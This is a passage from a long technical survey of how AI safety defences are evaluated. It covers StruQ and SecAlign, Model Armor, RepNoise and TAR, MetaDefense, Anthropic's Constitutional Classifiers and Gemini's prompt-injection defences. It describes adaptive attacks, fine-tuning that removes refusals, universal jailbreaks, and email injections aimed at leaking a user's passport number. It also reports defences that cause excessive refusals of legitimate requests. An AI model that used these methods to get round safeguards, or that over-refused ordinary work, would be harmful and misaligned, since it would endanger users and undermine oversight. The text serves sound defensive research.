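Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, present evidence that StruQ and SecAlign teach models to rely on surface features of the input rather than to tell data from instructions. A model that had learned to tell them apart should ignore an injection however the attacker words it. The researchers tested both defences on Llama 3 and Mistral models using only harmless inputs, changing one surface feature at a time.

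In their main experiment, the researchers put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and recorded how often the model refused each. On MMLU questions, the defended models refused the first question at most 6% of the time. The Llama model refused the second question 90% of the time with StruQ and 34% with SecAlign, compared with 4% for the undefended version. With five questions in one prompt, a Mistral model with StruQ was more likely to refuse a question the later it appeared.

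This is a fault only if the second question is a legitimate request, since StruQ trains the model to ignore a second instruction in the data. But it fits Meta-SecAlign's independent finding that the original SecAlign ignored users' requests because they came last. In both cases, the model seems to have used position as a shortcut for recognising an attack.

The evidence about trigger words is weaker. Li and colleagues added words that often occur in attacks to 113 harmless prompts. The Llama model refused 7% of these prompts without a defence, 12% with StruQ and 16% with SecAlign. The Mistral model with SecAlign refused none. The increase of up to 50 points in the paper's summary comes from a separate filter that screens prompts, not from a model trained with StruQ or SecAlign.

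Shortcuts like these would help explain the large attack gaps. A model that learns to recognise the form of the injections in its training data will do well on a static benchmark with similar attacks, but an adaptive search keeps trying new forms until one succeeds. Nasr and colleagues compare this to image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed and lasting gains came only from generating new attacks throughout training.

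Different models may also learn different shortcuts. On Llama, StruQ caused far more refusals of the second question than SecAlign did, but on Mistral SecAlign caused more (90%, against 62% for StruQ). A researcher who used one of these models as a stand-in for the other would have been wrong about which defence was more disruptive.

Meta-SecAlign seems to have reduced the problem. Chen and colleagues gave the 70B model 804 sentences phrased as commands and asked it to rewrite them without obeying them. It did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model, so it hadn't just learned to shut down whenever the data contained a command. Removing that shortcut made the model more useful, but the adaptive search still got past its defence.

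### Testing a closed filter through queries

Outsiders can sometimes test a closed defence directly. Google's Model Armor is a filter that checks text for injections before the text reaches a model. Google doesn't publish the filter's weights or training data, but customers can put it in front of any model they choose. Nasr and colleagues put it in front of four models and ran the same search on the same 80 cases. They gave the search the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt.

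| Model | Search ASR without Model Armor | Search ASR with it | Utility without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 90% | 74%, 59% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 56% | 72%, 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 82% | 57%, 51% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 96% | 82% | 73%, 58% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack had an ASR of 28% behind the filter, close to the 30% without it. The search raised the ASR behind the filter to 90%. Since the filter and the model were both genuine, the difference between 28% and 90% is an attack gap. The filter stopped some attacks in every row, but it considerably reduced ordinary usefulness.

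This test was possible because Model Armor is separate from the model, so a tester can switch it on and off. Outsiders can query a model defended with Instruction Hierarchy, but they can't remove the defence to measure its effect. The same is true of any resistance to injection that Google has trained into Gemini.

A separable filter also lets outsiders measure how much the choice of model matters. With Model Armor, robustness was 18% on the open Llama model, 10% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% on GPT-5 Mini. A researcher who had tested the filter only on Llama would have been roughly right about Gemini (a model gap of 8 points) but much too pessimistic about GPT-5 Mini (a gap of −26 points). The first gap amounts to about six cases and could be chance, but the second is too large for that.

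These gaps apply to one attack with a limited budget. Nasr and colleagues expect that a longer search would also beat GPT-5 Mini in most cases, which would shrink the second gap. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and the competitors attempted, while at least one competitor succeeded in each of them.

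## Fine-tuning safeguards whose results change when re-run

In a prompt injection, the attacker controls only text that the model reads, but someone who downloads an open model can also fine-tune it and leave out any filters. A few steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples usually remove a chatbot's trained refusals. Several groups have therefore tried to build safeguards that are part of the weights and survive further training.

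Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two of these safeguards in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the weights the inventors had released, which are the same ones an attacker would download. Neither the model nor the defence was a stand-in, so any change in the results comes from how the testers attacked or scored the model.

### The two safeguards

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, describe a safeguard called RepNoise, which they trained into the open chatbot Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training minimises

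L_harmless − β · L_harmful + α · KL( p(z | x) ‖ N(0, I) ).

L_harmless and L_harmful are the model's prediction errors on harmless and harmful text. z is the model's internal representation of a harmful text x, and KL measures how far the distribution of z is from random noise, N(0, I). The first term preserves ordinary abilities, and the second makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. The third turns the representations of harmful text into noise, so that later training has little useful information to start from.

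A classifier scored the harmfulness of each model's answers from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the RepNoise model between 0.08 and 0.13.

The second safeguard is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first scramble the model's representations of dangerous topics, much as RepNoise does. They then choose the weights θ that minimise

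λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack of up to 64 steps, and E is the average over many such attacks. L_TR is low if the safeguard still works after the attack, and L_retain is low if the model keeps its other abilities. For dangerous knowledge, L_TR is lower the more uncertain the model stays about the next word. The method resembles adversarial training for image classifiers, except that the simulated attacker changes weights instead of pixels.

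Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. The undefended model scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%. The first version of the paper reported an average score of 31.3% across 28 different fine-tuning attacks and claimed that TAR resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

### What the retest changed

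| Change | Safeguard | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order of training examples, best of five runs | RepNoise | 0.10–0.13 | almost as harmful as the undefended model | attack |
| Random order of training examples, best of five runs | TAR | two attacks failed, one reached about 45% | over 60% for all three | attack |
| Standard training program | RepNoise | results varied between runs | consistently like the undefended model | mainly attack |
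| Different learning-rate schedule | TAR | results varied between runs | consistently recovered most of the accuracy | attack |
| Chat format, with the whole answer scored | TAR, first release | 24% | over 45% | measurement |
| Test questions absent from the training data | RepNoise | like the undefended model | no clear change | measurement |

The first row covers the two highest of three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. Rosati and colleagues' program always presented the training examples in the same order, so repeating the test gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The original figures for both safeguards were accurate, since they fell within the range of the new ones, but each was a single result from a wide distribution.

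An attacker can repeat the attack and keep the best result. If one run succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3, a tester who runs the attack once will see the safeguard hold 70% of the time, but an attacker who runs it five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The extra runs seem to fit within TAR's own threat model, which allows an attacker 1,000 to 5,000 steps, since five runs of 1,000 steps add up to 5,000. An accuracy of 60% means the attack recovered more than three quarters of the accuracy the safeguard had suppressed, measured from the 25% expected from guessing.

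The standard training program computed the error only on the answers, while Rosati and colleagues' program also counted the questions and the blank padding that makes examples equally long. Qi and colleagues attribute the stronger attack to the change of program, but their appendix shows that they also sampled the model's answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely word. Part of the difference could therefore come from how they measured the results. The comparison with the undefended model is still fair because they tested both models in the same way.

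The learning-rate result also suggests how TAR works. In the failed attacks, the gradients were very large in the first few steps, and the updates seem to have damaged the model. With a different learning-rate schedule this mostly didn't happen, and the attack succeeded. The safeguard may therefore have disrupted particular training runs without removing much knowledge, which resembles gradient masking in image classifiers.

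### When only the measurement changes

The chat-format result involved no fine-tuning. The usual way to score WMDP is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D right after the question. Qi and colleagues instead put the same questions in Llama's normal chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the full answer. The first TAR release then scored above 45%. Under the usual method, adding only the beginning-of-text marker raised its score from 24.0% to 39.8%.

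This corrects the original test, which understated what the model knew before any attack. It also matters for security because anyone can choose the format. The scoring method has to suit the format too. The undefended model's score fell from 71.1% to 56.5% when the testers used the chat format but still checked only the first letter, probably because chat answers often begin with a sentence.

Another fault in the RepNoise evaluation had little effect on the result. About 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train the safeguard and to attack it. Qi and colleagues built new datasets with no overlap and again found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

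Changes caused by a stronger attack should be treated separately from changes caused by different scoring. A stronger attack reveals an attack gap and can only lower the measured robustness. A new scoring method changes what counts as success, so it can raise or lower the figure, and the old and new figures aren't directly comparable.

Averaging results can also hide a failure. Of the 28 attacks on TAR, two used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute and trains a small set of added weights. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that LoRA largely broke the safeguard, but their headline figure was an average. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 27% and two raise it to 65%. The average is below 30%, but an attacker would use one of the two that work.

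### Whether the knowledge was gone

Both safeguards were meant to remove harmful information. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, places RepNoise among defences that eliminate harmful representations. Rosati and colleagues had some evidence for this, since a simple classifier using the model's internal states was worse at telling harmful from harmless text after RepNoise training.

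Qi and colleagues tested whether the safeguards had removed the harmful information by fine-tuning on data that didn't contain it. For RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's ability to answer harmful questions. For TAR, fine-tuning on text that the safeguard was designed to leave alone largely restored the biosecurity score. Since the data couldn't have supplied the information, much of it must have remained in the weights. The simple classifier's failure to detect the information shows only that it had become harder to read out.

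TAR also did more damage than its original tests suggested. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 1.5% with the first release and 4.8% with the second. On MMLU, which Tamirisa and colleagues had used, it fell only from 65.7% to about 55%. The first release also complied with 58.3% of one set of harmful requests and the second with 32.2%, compared with 22.2% for the undefended model. Low scores on dangerous questions are weaker evidence that a safeguard works when the model has also lost other abilities, as with the weak agents that seemed to resist prompt injection.

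### The inventors' revisions

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the main problems and revised their paper. The data meant to preserve harmless abilities had contained a lot of the material the model was supposed to forget. After they cleaned the data and retrained the model, Qi and colleagues found scores between 24.3% and 28.1% in all four formats. But the retrained model often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

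Tamirisa and colleagues also found that their training software had been replacing their chosen random seeds with a default, so their test attacks used only data orders that had already occurred during the safeguard's own training. After fixing this, they too saw results vary at 1,000 steps, but found them consistent up to 500. The revised paper mostly uses 500-step attacks, runs each three times, and reports an average of 35.2% for TAR over 26 attacks. Four simpler safeguards averaged 61% to 66%, so TAR does seem to make many attacks harder. But an average over three runs doesn't show the attacker's best run, which is the one they would keep.

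TAR's robustness also depends on the attacks used in its training. The model scored 58.7% after one kind of attack that had beaten earlier versions. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of that attack to the training, its score fell to 29.7%. They take this as a sign that developers can patch weaknesses one by one, but it could equally mean that the next unfamiliar attack will work.

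Rosati and colleagues had warned in their paper that RepNoise was not yet a comprehensive defence, and that attacks using higher learning rates, more data or unfamiliar kinds of harmful question could still defeat it. Most of the retest stayed within the conditions for which they had reported success, so the warning only partly applies to its results.

Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims about such safeguards, without concluding that the safeguards are worthless. They compare these claims to a safe's rating, which may certify that the safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. By that standard, saying that a safeguard withstands "500 steps of these kinds of fine-tuning" is better than calling it "tamper-resistant", provided that the claim holds in the worst run.

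### Defending a fine-tuning service

Some companies keep their models' weights private but let customers fine-tune the models. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a separate copy of the model on them, and the customer sends requests to that copy. A malicious customer can mix harmful examples into the upload. The provider has more ways to defend against this than the publisher of an open model, because it controls the earlier safety training, the fine-tuning and the system that generates answers.

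Academics control none of these, so they mostly test defences for such services on open models with about 7 billion parameters. Jiang and Pan (2025) explain in *MetaDefense* that commercial services are often expensive and restrict access, and that open models allow transparent, reproducible comparisons. Hardware is probably another reason. In their tests, a 7-billion-parameter model used 26.3 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one of their graphics cards. TAR, which has to simulate attacks throughout training, needed eight larger cards for a model with 8 billion parameters.

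MetaDefense trains a model to judge whether a request is harmful before answering it, and to judge its own partial answer as it writes. For each check, the system adds a short question to the text and compares the probabilities the model gives to the words "harmful" and "harmless". If "harmful" is more likely, the model stops. Otherwise, it generates about γ · P(harmless) more tokens before the next check, with γ usually set to 32. For example, if P(harmless) is 0.9, the model writes about 29 tokens before checking again.

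The main tests used LLaMA-2-7B and two models with 3 billion parameters. In one test, the attacker fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on a news-sorting task in which 10% of the examples were harmful, with answers that began by agreeing to the request. The attack success rate was 79.7% with ordinary safety training, 74.4% with RepNoise and 0.2% with MetaDefense.

Jiang and Pan then tried the same task and attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a snapshot from November 2023 and OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

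| Configuration | ASR | Accuracy on the news task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original model | 15.0% | 83.5% |
| Original model after the attack | 54.0% | 91.0% |
| MetaDefense training, then the attack, with checks during use | 1.5% | 91.0% |

The GPT-3.5 test gives a rare check on the open stand-ins. With MetaDefense, the same attack on the same task had success rates of 0.2%, 2.0% and 7.9% on the three open models. Each was within about 6 points of the GPT-3.5 result, so the choice of model mattered little for this one attack.

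But the test reproduced only part of the proposed defence. In a real service, the provider would run the checks inside its own system, where customers couldn't switch them off. Jiang and Pan were customers, so they ran the checks themselves, asking the model about each request and then about its output every 16 tokens. A malicious customer with the same access would skip them. The 1.5% is therefore an estimate of what would happen if OpenAI adopted the checks. It suggests that the defended GPT-3.5 could still recognise harmful requests after the attack, which is the hardest part of the defence to predict from another model.

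They also couldn't change how OpenAI screens uploaded data. The harmful examples raised the ASR from 15% to 54%, but if screening removed some of them, the attack was weaker than intended. Screening could also affect the defence, because the MetaDefense recipe for open models includes 2,500 harmful questions with harmful answers. A provider could train on these freely, but an outsider has to get them through the same screening that an attacker faces.

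The three configurations don't show which part of MetaDefense made the difference, because the last one adds both the training and the checks. On LLaMA-2-7B, the attack success rate was still 71.2% with the checks but not the training, so the training was essential there. For GPT-3.5, there is no comparison with the checks alone, or with ordinary safety training followed by the same attack.

Each configuration also has only one published figure, with no measure of variation between runs. Repeated runs would be valuable, given how much the order of examples mattered for RepNoise and TAR. The attack on GPT-3.5 wasn't adaptive either. On one of the smaller open models, Jiang and Pan did try an attack that added false statements that the text was harmless, and the ASR stayed at or below 0.2%. But that attack used a single fixed trick, and an attacker who knew about the checks could search for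 training examples that undermine them.

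## Companies testing their own defences: Claude's classifiers and Gemini

Jiang and Pan had to run MetaDefense's checks from outside OpenAI's system, but OpenAI could have built them in. A company that owns a model can install any defence, attack the model and defence together, and repeat the test after every update, so it should be able to avoid the defence gap and most of the model gap. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published detailed tests of defences on their own models. These tests used the real Claude and Gemini models but still relied on some substitutes, including earlier versions of a defence, computer-generated prompts and simulated email tools.

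### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's defence against *universal jailbreaks* for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a subject, in effect giving its user a model without safeguards.

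The defence consists of two classifiers, both of which are language models. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and the output classifier reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway.

Training starts from a *constitution*, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The chemistry version permits explanations of household chemicals and forbids content about acquiring restricted ones. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each item. Software then translates and rephrases them, or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also add harmless text from contractors. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

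The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. Its training minimises

λ · L_next + Σₖ L(y, pₖ).

pₖ is the classifier's estimate, after k tokens, of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The label y is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and L measures the error of the estimate. L_next is the usual error in predicting the next token, and including it in training keeps the classifier from drifting too far from ordinary language modelling. In use, the system stops the answer once pₖ passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless answers, so a robustness figure means little without the same system's refusal rate.

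### Five systems under one name

Anthropic has published results for several systems called Constitutional Classifiers.

| System | Test | Result | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 people, about 4,700 hours | no universal jailbreak | about 44% |
| Later method, similar subjects | prompts people had sent to the prototype | ASR below 0.5% | about 1.7% |
| Later method, chemical weapons only | generated prompts | ASR 4.4%, against 86% without classifiers | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
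| Public trial, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | one universal jailbreak | not published |
| Production system, 2026 | about 1,700 hours | no universal jailbreak | 0.05% |

For the prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, but nine succeeded on more than six. The number of hours is an estimate from usage logs, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

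Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a universal jailbreak, since a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that building a weapon takes many steps, all of which must succeed. In their simplified model, a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Their most successful attacker got full detail on six of the ten questions, and they assume half detail on the rest, so the average chance of success per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The chance of completing N steps is then lower than with an unguarded model by a factor of (0.95/0.77)ᴺ, which is about 8 for ten steps and more than 30,000 for 50.

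The model supports Sharma and colleagues' focus on universal jailbreaks when a process is long, but much less when it is short. It also assumes that nobody can retry a failed step, though the researchers acknowledge that a non-expert might recover from some errors by asking again.

The prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unfit for general use, so it was a stand-in for a usable system. The later classifiers were smaller, had a longer list of permitted content and used recalibrated thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tested a version of these classifiers on a sample of the prompts attackers had used against the prototype, and fewer succeeded. But the attackers had tuned those prompts to the prototype and never seen the new system. Many attackers had also reworded the questions so heavily that even a model without safety training gave harmful answers only 16% of the time.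 Sharma and colleagues warn that these results may not be fully representative.

The 4.4% figure also comes from a static attack. The researchers generated prompts from known techniques and from attacks on earlier prototypes, then kept those that worked on a model without safety training. This resembles the image-classifier tests that built attacks on an undefended copy, although some prompts were designed to get past classifiers. The researchers also set the thresholds to catch as many prompts as possible from their own jailbreak collection, which may have made the result look better.

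When the paper came out, one system had withstood thousands of hours of human attack, and a different one had raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. No single system had been shown to do both.

### The public trial

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. Anthropic did not specify which classifiers were in use, but the subject matches the later version.

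People had spent a similar number of hours on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. The lower refusal rate may explain the difference, but the conditions also changed. Participants in the public trial could use an automatic grader to check whether each answer was detailed enough, while most people attacking the prototype got feedback only after submitting a report. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could watch for repeated attempts and patch weaknesses. The trial was therefore a harder test than the generated prompts, and in some ways harder than real use.

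Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary from January 2026, later combined these results. It reports that "the first generation" cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak. The first two figures come from the test on generated prompts. The universal jailbreak matches the public trial, since the original bug bounty found none.

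### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that using two classifiers to judge prompts and answers separately created weaknesses. Their new system judges each answer together with its prompt. It starts with a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of Claude's internal activations and takes almost no computing power to run. If the probe's score is high, a second classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Of a million exchanges, about 55,000 reach the second classifier, and the system refuses about 500.

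Outsiders can't add such a probe to Claude, and Anthropic itself used a stand-in for part of the work. It ran the experiments on the probe's design with Claude Sonnet 4, but the final system protects Sonnet 4.5, and its probe reads that model's activations.

The researchers compared four systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

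| System | Model guarded | Vulnerabilities found | Attackers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, rebuilt | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

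The production system had the lowest rate, about 5 vulnerabilities per million queries, but the counts are small. If vulnerabilities turn up at random and the production system is as weak as the two classifiers in sequence, 198,000 queries would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. If it is as weak as the rebuilt previous generation, they would reveal one or none about 12% of the time. The figures are therefore mild evidence that the production system improves on the previous generation, and almost no evidence that it improves on the two-classifier system.

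Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, giving attackers sample questions and scoring guides, and raising the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, in which case the newer systems did better than the raw rates suggest. The guarded models differed as well, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

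The reported drop in refusal rates depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% was an increase of about 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of a month's real traffic that the new system flagged. Against the rebuilt previous generation, which refused 0.073%, the drop is about 32%. That rebuild used different models and thresholds from the original, so even a company comparing its own systems can have a defence gap.

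The bounty programme also did not attract the strongest possible attackers. Its participants found no universal jailbreak against the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody has reported one against the production system, which received only about a third as many queries in the bounty.

### Eight defences for Gemini

Google DeepMind has concentrated on prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of adaptive attacks that the company runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. In a typical test, the user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event in which an attacker has hidden text meant to make Gemini send them the user's passport number.

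The researchers tested the real core Gemini model in a simulated setting, without the extra safeguards that surround the public product. They generated the conversations and private data and supplied simplified email and calendar functions. Their main attacks used only Gemini's outputs and, in some cases, its probabilities. They dropped GCG, which needs gradients, because another search method had worked better in early trials.

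Each search produced a set of injections, and the researchers tested the best one on 500 conversations not used in the search. This test is harder for the attacker than the one by Nasr and colleagues, whose search could write a new injection for every case. Even so, the best attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 succeeded at least 72% of the time in each of the 12 scenarios, and a highly successful injection cost less than $10 to create.

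The researchers then tested eight defences on one calendar scenario, in which the best attack on the undefended model had succeeded every time. The table gives the highest attack success rate from three search methods.

| Defence | Attack built without the defence | Attack built against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
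| Paraphrasing the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning placed after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini checks its own answer | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier compares answer with retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier compares answer with user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The adaptive attack was stronger against six of the defences but weaker against the other two, even though the attacker had more information. For the classifier that reads the retrieved text, a tester who reported only the adaptive result would have given an ASR of 14.8%, although an existing injection succeeded 68.2% of the time. Shi and colleagues suspect that these two defences gave the search poor feedback while remaining easy to beat, much like gradient masking in image classifiers. An attacker can use either method, so the higher figure in each row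 is the better estimate.

The warning and the classifier that reads the user's request did best, but Shi and colleagues think both probably overfit to the simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra action. The warning tells Gemini not to reveal private information, which would also hinder a user who wants to send a passport number to a travel agent.

Google tested a ninth defence, which monitors a model's attention patterns, on Gemma-2-9B instead of Gemini because experimenting with the defence was expensive. Gemma-2-9B is one of Google's small open models, the kind of stand-in an academic without access to Gemini would use.

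### Training Gemini to ignore injections

For Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind also trained the model itself. The researchers collected injections that had worked and generated safe responses to them with the help of the warning. They kept only the responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's. They included the email function in training but left out the calendar, to test whether the training carried over to an unfamiliar tool.

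The protection carried over unevenly. The success rate of TAP, the rewriting attack that StruQ's inventors had also used, fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5 in the email scenario, but only from 100% to 94.6% in the calendar scenario. Another search attack's success rate fell from 98.6% to zero in the calendar scenario. Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which is in percentage points (from 89% to 42%). An attacker with a choice of methods would use TAP and face almost no extra difficulty in the calendar scenario.

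Old attacks made Gemini 2.5 look much more robust. Shi and colleagues had 1,799 prompts with injections optimised on Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They say that without new adaptive attacks they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. The prompts covered other tools, so the gap between 18% and 94.6% isn't an exact measure of the error. But it shows how a company can be misled by using its own previous model as a stand-in.

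The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the injection training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues think the newer model's greater capability probably offset some of the benefit. Testing a version of Gemini 2.5 without the training would isolate its effect, but only Google could make that version, and Shi and colleagues report no such test.

Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the warning, the rate on Gemini 2.0 was already down to 10.8%, so most of the protection in this scenario came from the warning and a little came from the newer model. The training is still useful if the warning is impractical or if attackers find a way around it.

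### Newer tests from 2026

Companies increasingly use automated attacks to train and test their models. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, describes pairing such attacks with training as common practice in industry. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes using an automated attacker of the same name to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, then using it again to measure the model's robustness. The tests included settings unlike those in training, but a model can learn to resist one attacker and remain vulnerable to another. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work, which used the same attack methods in training and testing.

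A public competition gives a partial check from outside. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search by Nasr and colleagues had earlier succeeded in 100% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two Gemini figures are compatible because the search needed only one success per case, while the competition counted every failed attempt and required the attack to stay hidden from the user.

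The competition's results also matter for a company that reuses attacks from its older models. Attacks that beat the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. If each new version is more robust than the last, the company's old attacks will become less and less informative.

### What owners can test and outsiders can't

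Testing the real components can reveal faults that a stand-in wouldn't have. During the prototype bounty, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer. A researcher who rebuilt the classifiers from the paper would have had different software and would not have found the error.

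Companies can also track their own defences over time. Google DeepMind has run its attacks on successive Gemini versions since early 2024, and Shi and colleagues report that robustness didn't improve as general ability did, and sometimes got worse. Google describes a similar cycle of finding new attacks and updating the defences for its Workspace products, which include Gmail. Only the company can measure how often a classifier refuses real users, because only it has access to the traffic.

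Outsiders can't verify much of this. Anthropic published an example constitution for chemical weapons but withheld some details of its method for security reasons. Without access to the classifiers, outsiders can't confirm that the production system in the 2026 paper is the one protecting Claude today, or repeat the test with the same thresholds. They can attack the public version of Gemini, but they can't remove its extra safeguards to check the figures for the core model. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues responded to this kind of secrecy in *STACK* (2025) by building an open pipeline modelled on closed ones such as Anthropic's.

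Some outsiders get closer to testing the deployed classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the classifiers. Their paper doesn't report those results separately, so readers can't tell which version each group attacked or how long that version withstood the attacks.

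## An audit of 72 papers, and one model name with many versions

Like Anthropic's paper, academic papers on language models often don't identify the exact version tested, and some draw conclusions about models their authors never tested. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2026) counted how often each happens in security research.

They searched the 2023 and 2024 proceedings of eight leading conferences, four in computer security and four in software engineering. From more than 1,000 candidates, they kept the 72 papers that dealt with security and depended on a language model. Of these, 38 study the security or safety of language models themselves, and the other 34 use the models for tasks such as finding vulnerabilities in software.

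Fifteen researchers checked the papers for nine common faults, which they call pitfalls. Two of them read each paper independently and then discussed their differences. A larger group settled the 25 of 648 ratings on which a pair could not agree. The reviewers labelled each pitfall as present, partly present, likely present, not present, does not apply or unclear from the text. "Likely present" meant that the pitfall was probable but the paper had no explicit evidence of it. The reviewers also noted whether the paper itself discussed the problem. Every paper had at least one pitfall that was fully or partly present.

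### Surrogate claims and unidentified versions

Researchers commit the *surrogate fallacy* if they generalise from the models they tested to other models, often larger and more capable ones, without enough evidence. In an example from the reviewers' guidelines, a paper tests an attack on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and claims that the attack also works on much larger or proprietary models such as GPT. *Model ambiguity* means that a paper lacks the details a reader needs to identify the exact model, such as the snapshot date.

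| Label | Surrogate fallacy | Model ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 14 papers (19.4%) | 53 papers (73.6%) |
| Partly present | 19 papers (26.4%) | 9 papers (12.5%) |
| Likely present | 1 paper (1.4%) | none |
| Total | 34 papers (47.2%) | 62 papers (86.1%) |
| Discussed by the paper's authors | 5 papers | none |

The surrogate count depends more on the reviewers' judgement than the model ambiguity count does. Agreement between reviewers was 0.27 for the surrogate fallacy, the lowest of the nine pitfalls, and 0.69 for model ambiguity, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Under the guidelines, reviewers were to use "present" only for explicit claims and "partly present" for very vague ones, such as a remark about what "LLMs" in general cannot do. The count of 14 papers labelled "present" is therefore more reliable than the total of 34.

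A paper had the model ambiguity pitfall if it omitted any required detail, unless only one version of the model existed when the paper came out. A paper could name an open model correctly and still fail because it didn't identify the exact revision of the downloaded files. The 73.6% figure (53 papers) can therefore include papers that gave more detail than just "GPT-4".

### Three models that could be "GPT-4"

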